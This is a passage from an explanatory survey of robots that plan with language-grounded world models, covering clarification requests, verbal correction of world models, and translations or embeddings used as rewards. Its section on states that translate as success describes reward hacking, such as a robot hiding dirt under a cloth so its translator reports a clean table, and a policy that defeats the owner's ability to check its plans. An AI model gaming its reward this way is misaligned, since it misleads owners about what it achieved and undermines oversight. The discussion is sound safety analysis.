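If the model assigns a 30% chance to the user being left-handed, "none of the above" gets a probability of about 0.3, because no plan would suit a left-handed user. With a threshold of 0.2, the robot would ask.

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS with a robot arm that had to put a cup in one of two bins. The table shows what happened in 20 trials with ambiguous instructions, where the first row is a version of FOREWARN that cannot ask for clarification:

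| Method | Right action | Wrong action | Justified request for help | Unnecessary request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOREWARN | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| UPS with questions | 65% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| UPS after learning from corrections | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Asking for help reduced the robot's wrong actions from eight to two. After learning from corrections, the robot succeeded more often but made four mistakes because it no longer asked for help when it should have. These numbers are small, but an owner with a fragile glass might prefer a robot that asks more, even if it succeeds less often.

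UPS also needed less human control than two older methods. In the cup task, people controlled the arm for about 6% of the steps with UPS, 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked for help because several copies of its policy disagreed. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as one step of human control, which favours UPS.

The guarantee assumes that the narrations are correct. If the world model predicts that a cup will land in the bin when it would hit the edge, the narration describes a success, and the language model can assign high confidence to the wrong plan. UPS is therefore good at detecting uncertainty about what the user wants, but it cannot detect uncertainty about what the robot's actions will do.

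### Correcting the model behind the plan

When a plan is bad because the world model is wrong, choosing between plans does not solve the problem. *Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting a person correct the world model in words. The agent imagines a plan and shows it to the person as a sequence of states. The person can then point out better actions or describe how the environment really works. Because the world model takes text as input, a description changes its predictions immediately, and the agent can practise in the corrected model before it acts.

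One test of the idea used a game called Messenger, in which the player has to fetch a message, take it to a goal and avoid an enemy. Twelve kinds of character, such as a mage or a plane, can play any of these roles, and a short manual describes what each one does. In one game, a world model without the manual mistook a whale carrying the message for the enemy, so it predicted that touching the whale would bring a penalty and end the game. A person who saw this prediction could correct it with one sentence. Without language, they would have to draw the correct sequence of grids.

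The agents practised only in imagination, with an expert suggesting better actions. A perfect game scores 1.5 points, and running into the enemy loses the agent a point. In the hardest games, which had new combinations of characters in new roles, agents with the manual averaged 0.62 points and agents without it averaged −0.21. When familiar groups of characters had new roles, the averages were 0.96 with the manual and −0.41 without it.

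In this experiment, the manual stood in for a person, and the agent received it once at the start. Nobody looked at a plan and noticed a mistake. The results show that a correct description can repair a world model, but not that people would find the errors. Putting the plan into words could make errors easier to find, since a person who reads "I will avoid the whale" can see the misunderstanding at once instead of having to work it out from a series of grids.

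### Turning a sentence into a reward

Somniloquy's translator can also help to train a policy from scratch. The user writes a goal, and the agent earns a reward in its imagination when the translation of its rollout says that it has reached this goal. If $f(s_{0:t+1})$ is the translation of the latent states from $s_0$ to $s_t$, and $\ell_g$ is the goal, the reward is

$$R(s_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(s_{0:t+1}) \models \ell_g \text{ and } f(s_{0:t}) \not\models \ell_g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

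The symbol ⊨ means "implies". Barker and Leonetti use the simplest possible test for this: the translation implies the goal if it contains the exact words of the goal. The second condition makes sure that the reward goes to the first state at which this happens. Here is an invented example with five states and the goal "go to the red key":

| State | Translation of the rollout so far | Reward | Naive reward |
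|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | "I will stay where I am" | 0 | 0 |
| $s_1$ | "I will move" | 0 | 0 |
| $s_2$ | "I will move and go to the red key" | 1 | 0 |
| $s_3$ | "I will move and go to the red key" | 0 | 0 |
| $s_4$ | "I will move and go to the red key" | 0 | 1 |

The naive version translates the whole rollout once and rewards the last state, so it credits whatever the agent did after reaching the key. This makes it harder to learn which actions mattered.

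The formula would give the agent two rewards if the translation mentioned the key at $s_2$, left it out at $s_3$ and mentioned it again at $s_4$. Barker and Leonetti's training program prevents this by ending the imagined episode at the first success.

Barker and Leonetti tested the method in GoToLocal, a BabyAI grid-world task in which the agent has to go to a particular object. The world model and translator first learned from 50,000 steps of random movement, without rewards. The researchers then froze both and used only experience simulated by the world model to train four policies, one each for reaching the red key, the blue ball, the green ball and the purple box. For comparison, they also trained policies with the naive reward, and with a reward predictor that had learned from recordings labelled with whether the agent had reached each goal.

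All three kinds of policy succeeded in every test episode in the real environment after 100 updates. They differed only during training, when success in imagination rose more slowly with the naive reward than with Somniloquy's reward or the one based on true labels, which did about equally well.

Barker and Leonetti emphasise that the environment never provides a reward. However, the narrator uses the simulator's record to write down which objects the agent went to, which is the same information the true labels contain. The advantage is that one set of narrations covers every goal the narrator can describe, so nobody has to relabel the recordings for each new goal.

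### States that translate as success

A policy trained in this way learns to reach states that the translator describes as success, whether or not the agent has succeeded. Suppose a household robot has the goal "the table is clean". In all the recordings, a table without visible dirt was clean, so the translator learned to write "the table is clean" whenever the latent state represents a plain surface. If the robot can cover the dirt with a cloth more easily than wipe it away, training will favour using the cloth.

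Such errors matter far more when the translation is used as a reward than when it is only reported. Suppose the translator wrongly labels one in every thousand states a success. A robot that only reports its plans would rarely be affected. But training pushes a policy towards states with a high reward, so if one of the mislabelled states is easier to reach than the goal, the policy can end up there nearly every time. The translator's average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk.

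The owner also can no longer use the translator to check the robot's plans. After training, the translation would say that the table will be clean, because the robot has learned to produce plans that translate into this sentence. A second translator that was not used in the training would be more likely to reveal the cloth.

Errors in the world model cause a similar problem. The policy might learn to push the dirt through the table if the world model wrongly predicts that this is possible. In ordinary training, the agent would try this, the narrator would describe the failure, and both models would learn from it. Barker and Leonetti froze their models, so a policy could exploit the same mistake until training ended.

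Their BabyAI experiment could hardly have revealed any of this, because the layout never changed and a small room has few states. For example, a room of 6 by 6 squares has 144 combinations of position and direction, and an agent taking 50,000 random steps would visit each one hundreds of times on average, leaving few unfamiliar states for the translator to get wrong. The goals were also easy to reach, so a shortcut would have given a policy little advantage.

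Rewarding exact word matches also depended on the narrator's fixed rules, which let Barker and Leonetti make sure that the words of the goal appeared only when the agent had reached it. With freer text, "I will not go to the red key" would earn the reward too. They suggest using BLEU, sentence embeddings or a language model as a judge instead, but these would give a policy more ways to earn the reward without reaching the goal. If the goal is "the cup is on the shelf", the sentence "the cup is on the floor" has a BLEU-4 score of 0.76. Qwen-AgentWorld's training showed that a model can learn phrases that raise a judge's score without making better predictions.

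A better test would use goals that are hard to reach in a larger environment that the recordings only partly cover. Barker and Leonetti already measure success both in imagination and in the real environment. If success kept rising in imagination but fell in the real environment, the policy would be exploiting the translator or the world model.

### Language goals without a translation

Other systems connect a goal in words to latent states without writing any sentences. Some, including GenRL, convert the goal and the imagined states into vectors in a shared space and reward the agent for bringing them closer together. *Grounded World Model* uses the same kind of comparison to choose between candidate plans. In a simulated test with new images and instructions, it completed 87% of 288 tasks, while ten robot models trained on the same demonstrations averaged 22%. Its task was easier, however,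 because it only had to pick from 12 recorded movements, while the other models had to generate theirs. With a real robot arm, it completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place steps, about as many as a planner that used one of Google's Gemini models (52).

Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, turn the instruction itself into latent states. Their system, LAGO, learns from demonstrations to predict what the latent state should be after a given fraction of the task. If a demonstration has *G* steps, counted from 0, and training starts at step *j*, then a later step *k* corresponds to the fraction

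$$\rho = \frac{k - j}{G - 1 - j}$$

With four subgoals, for example, LAGO predicts the states that should occur a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and at the end. The planner searches for actions whose predicted results pass close to these states, giving more weight to the earlier ones. LAGO predicts new subgoals each time it plans. On long routes that curve around hazards, it succeeded more than twice as often as a policy trained to imitate the same demonstrations.

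LAGO also did better than planners that used a vision-language model to score how well a situation matched the instruction. One of these planners had access to the environment's true dynamics, so mistakes in a world model cannot explain why it did worse. The scores were probably a poor guide, and a policy could exploit the same weakness in a translator.

Comparing vectors still leaves a risk of exploitation, but a planner has less opportunity for it when it can only choose from a few sensible plans. When *Grounded World Model* searched freely for a way to push a named cube, it never moved the wrong one, but it pushed the right one at least three centimetres in only 153 of 300 attempts. In the others, the action that scored best in imagination did not push the cube far enough in the simulator.

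These systems give the owner a score or a vector rather than a sentence they could object to. A designer could add a translator that reports the plan but has no influence on the policy's training. The policy would have no chance to learn which states the translator gets wrong, so the translator's sentences would be a more independent check on what the robot is about to do.
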